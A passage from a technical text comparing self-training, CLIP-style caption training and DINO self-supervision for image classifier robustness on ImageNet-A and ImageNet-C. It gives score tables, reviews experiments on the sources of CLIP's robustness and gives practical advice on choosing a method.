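Researchers trained the ResNeXt to predict the hashtags of 3.5 billion Instagram pictures and then trained it further on ImageNet's labels. Hashtags are unreliable, since a picture tagged "dog" may show only the dog's owner, but they contain information from outside the network. A pseudo-label is the teacher's own prediction, so it cannot correct a mistake that the teacher makes on every similar picture.

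CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, they turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers that a program can compare. Each training step uses a batch of n pictures with their captions. If s(a, b) is the scaled similarity between picture a and caption b, the loss for matching pictures to captions is

−(1/n) × Σ over a of ln[ exp(s(a, a)) / Σ over b of exp(s(a, b)) ].

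This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with the n captions in the batch in place of the 1,000 classes. A second loss matches captions to pictures in the same way. Losses that pull matching pairs together and push mismatched pairs apart are called contrastive.

CLIP can classify pictures without being trained on ImageNet labels, which is called zero-shot classification. The tester puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a lynx", encodes the phrases, and picks the class whose phrase is most similar to the picture. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, both from 2025, are successors to CLIP.

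DINO uses a student and a teacher, but no captions or labels:

1. Cut large and small crops from one picture, and alter their colours or blur them.
2. Give the large crops to the teacher and all the crops to the student.
3. Train the student to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same picture.
4. Move the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's.

In the version that *Growing to See* (2026) describes, each picture yields two large crops, covering 32% to 100% of its area, and eight small ones, covering 5% to 32%. The loss compares the two networks' probabilities with the same cross-entropy as for soft pseudo-labels. The teacher's update is

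teacher's parameters ← m × teacher's parameters + (1 − m) × student's parameters.

With m = 0.999, for example, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step.

In Noisy Student Training, a pseudo-label gives a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the first teacher learned from human labels. DINO also produces probabilities, but its outputs don't correspond to named classes. Training determines which images activate each output, and the largest network of the latest version, DINOv3, has about 256,000 outputs. DINO's teacher and student both start without any knowledge of classes, so DINO cannot inherit the confusion of lynxes with cats from a teacher trained on labels.

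With DINO, the risk is instead that both networks reach zero loss by giving the same confident output for every picture, and so learn nothing. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by spreading the teacher's targets for each batch across the outputs. It also adds a loss for individual patches and a term that pushes the features of different pictures apart.

A DINO network still needs labels before it can classify images. The usual method is a linear probe, which leaves the trained network unchanged and trains one layer on top of it with ImageNet's labels. "Without labels" therefore describes only the first and much longer stage of training. A tenth of DINOv3's training batches also consisted of ImageNet images without their labels.

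### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the next table, the first two rows come from Xie and colleagues, the linear probes from Siméoni and colleagues, and the zero-shot results from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Web-DINO is a DINO network with 7 billion parameters, trained on web images that were not carefully selected. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on human-made and automatic labels in JFT. CoCa is a Google network trained on captions and JFT.

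| Network | Training images | Labels or text before the test | Test protocol | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 3.5 billion | Hashtags, ImageNet labels | Fully trained classifier | 61.0 | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 1.3 million labelled, 81 million unlabelled | ImageNet labels, pseudo-labels | Fully trained classifier | 83.7 | 28.3 |
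| ViT-22B | 3–4 billion | JFT labels | Linear probe | 83.8 | – |
| Web-DINO | About 2 billion | None | Linear probe | 71.6 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | 145 million | None | Linear probe | 81.7 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | Over 1.7 billion | None | Linear probe | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | Captions | Linear probe | 84.6 | 30.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10 billion | Captions | Zero-shot | 90.5 | – |
| CoCa | 4.8 billion | Captions, JFT labels | Zero-shot | 90.2 | – |
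| Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion, 22 million videos | Captions | Linear probe | 89.0 | 22.7 |
| Perception Encoder | 5.4 billion, 22 million videos | Captions | Zero-shot | 92.6 | – |

Perception Encoder has the highest ImageNet-A accuracy in the table, slightly above the rough estimate of 90% for graduate students. It misclassified about 555 of the 7,500 photographs. Volunteers in an earlier study discarded 127 photographs as ambiguous or mislabelled, so those photographs could account for almost a quarter of its errors.

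DINOv3 has the best ImageNet-C score, 19.6, but this may not be the same measure as the older networks' scores. The first two rows give mCE. The DINOv3 results table marks its ImageNet-C column "lower is better" without naming the formula, so its figures could be mCE or plain error. After test-time adaptation, EfficientNet-L2 had an mCE of 22.0 and a plain error of 17.1%. At that ratio, a plain error of 19.6% would correspond to an mCE of about 25. DINOv3 therefore beats the unadapted EfficientNet-L2 (28.3) under either formula, but it beats the adapted one only if 19.6 is an mCE. Whether Perception Encoder and DINOv2 beat even the unadapted network depends on the formula.

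Image size also differs. Siméoni and colleagues tested the newer networks at 448 or 512 pixels, larger than the images in either edition of ImageNet-C. Testing at these sizes requires either enlarging the released images or applying the corruptions to larger photographs, and the two methods can give different scores.

*C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes an encoder trained to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and a third network that outlines objects. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 20 datasets that are generally as good as or better than those of other recent encoders. Both projects put much of their effort into describing individual parts of a picture, which ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C do not test.

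### Zero-shot tests and linear probes

A network's score on ImageNet-A can vary by several points depending on how testers turn it into a classifier. EVA-CLIP, a caption-trained network with 18 billion parameters, shows the largest difference in this comparison. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean, zero-shot | Clean, linear probe | ImageNet-A, zero-shot | ImageNet-A, linear probe |
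|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 85.4 | 89.3 | 92.6 | 89.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 84.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 83.9 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 81.6 |

Training one layer on ImageNet's labels comes with a gain of about four points in clean accuracy and a loss of four to seven points on ImageNet-A. Image size does not explain the loss for Perception Encoder, because both tests used 448 pixels. A likely reason is that the new layer, the only part that changes, learns to use cues that work on ImageNet's photographs but not on unusual ones. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier research that found a similar pattern when the whole network was trained further, with effective robustness falling almost steadily.

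DINOv3's 86.9% should therefore be compared with Perception Encoder's 89.0%, not with its 92.6%. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing zero-shot CLIP with ResNets trained on labelled images, because the comparison tests two whole systems and does not isolate the effect of the network design or the data.

DINOv3 is the closest match for Noisy Student because both networks have a clean accuracy of 88.4%. DINOv3 makes about 20% fewer errors on ImageNet-A and scores 81.4% on ImageNetV2, against about 80.8% for Noisy Student's EfficientNet-L2. These are modest gains for a network with 14 times as many parameters and at least 20 times as many distinct training images. The gain on ImageNet-C is larger, though its size depends on the formula used to calculate it.

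### Captions or images as the source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP's accuracy on shifted images is far above the trend for networks trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases in testing, and the contrastive loss.

Isolating the effect of captions requires pictures with both captions and reliable labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and the ImageNet-Captions dataset pairs 463,622 of the training images with their original titles, descriptions and tags. For 94% of the pictures, this text contains the name of the class.

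They then trained one ResNet-50 encoder on the captions, using CLIP's method, and others on the labels in the usual way. The caption-trained encoder had much lower clean accuracy, so a fair comparison also needs label-trained networks that saw fewer images. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Renditions | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
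| Captions, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all the images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

Training on captions brought no consistent gain in robustness. On ImageNetV2 and renditions, the caption-trained network scores between the two label-trained networks with similar clean accuracy, as it would if captions had no special effect. It does worse than both on sketches and better than both on ObjectNet. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template containing only the class name, clean accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, so the other words in the captions mostly hindered training. Starting with the original CLIP's text encoder, trained on 400 million captions, also raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

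In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the pictures used to train a robust CLIP model, 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC100M, but removed most of the text. They took a vision transformer that had learned only to match two altered copies of the same picture, and trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all 15 million pictures and captions. The two models had similar effective robustness, clearly above the ImageNet trend.

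The evidence did not support the other explanations either. In more than a hundred tests with different phrases and class names, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and mixing in random guesses also raised it while lowering accuracy. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses showed little or no effective robustness. Taori and colleagues had already ruled out the number of images as an explanation in experiments with subsets of ImageNet.

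Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of images CLIP was trained on explains nearly all of its robustness, and that captions matter mainly because they make varied pictures easy to collect. The evidence is strong for the four test sets in the table, because the first experiment used the same images for both methods. It does not extend to ImageNet-A, where all the networks trained on ImageNet-Captions scored below 4% and the filtering by ResNet-50 leaves almost no differences to measure. The study did not test ImageNet-C.

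### Similarity between training and test images

A varied collection could help by teaching a network more general features, or simply by containing pictures that resemble the test images. Li and colleagues, who built LAION-C, cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues from 2023 and 2024 showing that test sets defined by style, such as sketches, overlap with LAION-400M.

In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the LAION pictures most similar to the test images and trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so very similar pictures cannot explain most of CLIP's performance. In 2024 they separated ordinary photographs from renditions and found that much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on other renditions in its training data. The two results are compatible because CLIP seems to benefit greatly from sketches in general but may not need a near-copy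 of a test sketch.

ImageNet-A's photographs and their tags came from public websites, so a later web collection could contain some of the same photographs with the same text. A model trained on captions could then learn the correct labels for those photographs, while DINO would train only on the pictures. A tester with access to the training collection can search it for near-copies, as Yalniz and colleagues did with ImageNet's validation images.

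### Image selection, network size and training settings

DINOv3's training images came from a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram images. Siméoni and colleagues compared ways of selecting them, using the same training method and a shortened training run for each. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent.

| Selection | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 70.3 |
| Balanced across groups of similar pictures | 85.4 | 72.3 |
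| Pictures resembling chosen datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 |

Choosing pictures that resemble existing datasets mainly raised clean accuracy, while balancing the collection mainly raised accuracy on ObjectNet. None of these networks had labels during the main training, so both effects came from the choice of pictures. Noisy Student's filter is similar to choosing pictures by resemblance, because it kept JFT photographs that a small ImageNet classifier classified with some confidence. A more balanced selection might therefore improve the accuracy of self-trained networks on shifted images, but this experiment did not test pseudo-labels.

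DINOv2 beats Web-DINO by ten points on ImageNet-A, although it has only 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on only 145 million images. The careful selection of those images may also explain this gap, but the two networks' training settings differ too, so the cause is uncertain.

Network size can matter as much as the training images. Bolya and colleagues trained three sizes of Perception Encoder on the same collection. The image encoders had 0.09, 0.32 and 1.88 billion parameters, and the models' accuracies on ImageNet-A were 62.4%, 89.0% and 92.6% respectively. The larger networks also used larger input images, which helps with the small objects in ImageNet-A.

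Bolya and colleagues also changed the training procedure while keeping the same 2.3 billion captioned pictures and about the same amount of computation. Doubling the batch size raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and the average over six test sets, including ImageNet-A, by 1.1. Using larger pictures at the end of training added 0.5 points to clean accuracy and 1.4 to the average. They conclude that better training methods can improve robustness without new data.

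This is compatible with the result of Fang and colleagues, because they measured effective robustness and Bolya and colleagues measured accuracy. The changes Bolya and colleagues made may have moved the network along its existing trend, which is steep on ImageNet-A, instead of above it.

Zimmerli and colleagues also compared their 36 networks by training method. On average, image changes such as corruptions, masks and artistic styles made 34.3% of correct answers wrong for networks trained with labels, 28.4% for self-supervised networks and 27.9% for contrastive ones. This share was about 3 percentage points lower with ten times as many training images, and about 13 points lower with ten times as many parameters. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so the 3-point difference partly reflects network size. The small difference between self-supervised and contrastive training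 suggests that choosing between them matters less than size and image selection.

### What the comparison shows about self-training

None of these studies compares class pseudo-labels, captions and DINO's method by training the same network on the same pictures. The ImageNet-Captions experiment uses the same pictures but compares only captions with human labels. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) comes close to such a comparison for captions and DINO's method. It trained caption-based networks and Web-DINO on the same web collection, in sizes up to 7 billion parameters. However, many of its comparisons use questions about pictures, which test different abilities from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C.

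The published scores do not show that self-training is inferior to the other methods. On ImageNet-A, EfficientNet-L2 matches ViT-22B and beats DINOv2, although both are larger and ViT-22B was trained on billions of labelled images. The protocols differ, however: all of EfficientNet-L2's parameters were trained on ImageNet, while the other two models had only a linear probe trained on it.

The best evidence against self-training is the middle-sized Perception Encoder, which scores 5.3 points higher on ImageNet-A than EfficientNet-L2 even though its image encoder is smaller. But it learned from 5.4 billion captioned pictures, and its last training stage also included distillation, in which it learned to match the soft outputs of the largest Perception Encoder. Distillation uses a teacher and a student much as self-training does. Siméoni and colleagues likewise used their largest DINOv3 network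 to train the smaller ones.

### Choosing a method

A public network such as Perception Encoder or DINOv3 is a better starting point for classifying everyday objects than a new self-training project. Perception Encoder does better on unusual photographs and needs no labelled images for zero-shot use. DINOv3 scores better on corrupted images but needs labels for its final layer. Adding a linear probe to a caption-trained network may raise clean accuracy while making the classifier worse at the intended task, so the probe should be compared with the zero-shot version on shifted images.

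Training such networks from scratch is rarely practical. DINOv3's initial training alone took a million steps, with 4,096 images per batch, on 256 processors. Caption-based training also needs billions of images with useful text, and few tissue or satellite images come with such text.

Self-training is more attractive when a fairly accurate classifier already exists and many unlabelled images are available from the setting where it will be used. If the classifier is poor on those images, DINO is safer for the first stage because it does not depend on the classifier's predictions. A final layer can then be trained on the available labels.

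The methods can also be combined by starting with CLIP or DINOv2 and then training on pseudo-labels. In experiments by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, plain self-training sometimes made such networks much worse. A user who tries the combination should therefore keep a small labelled set of images from the new setting and use it to compare the self-trained network with one fine-tuned on the labelled training images alone.
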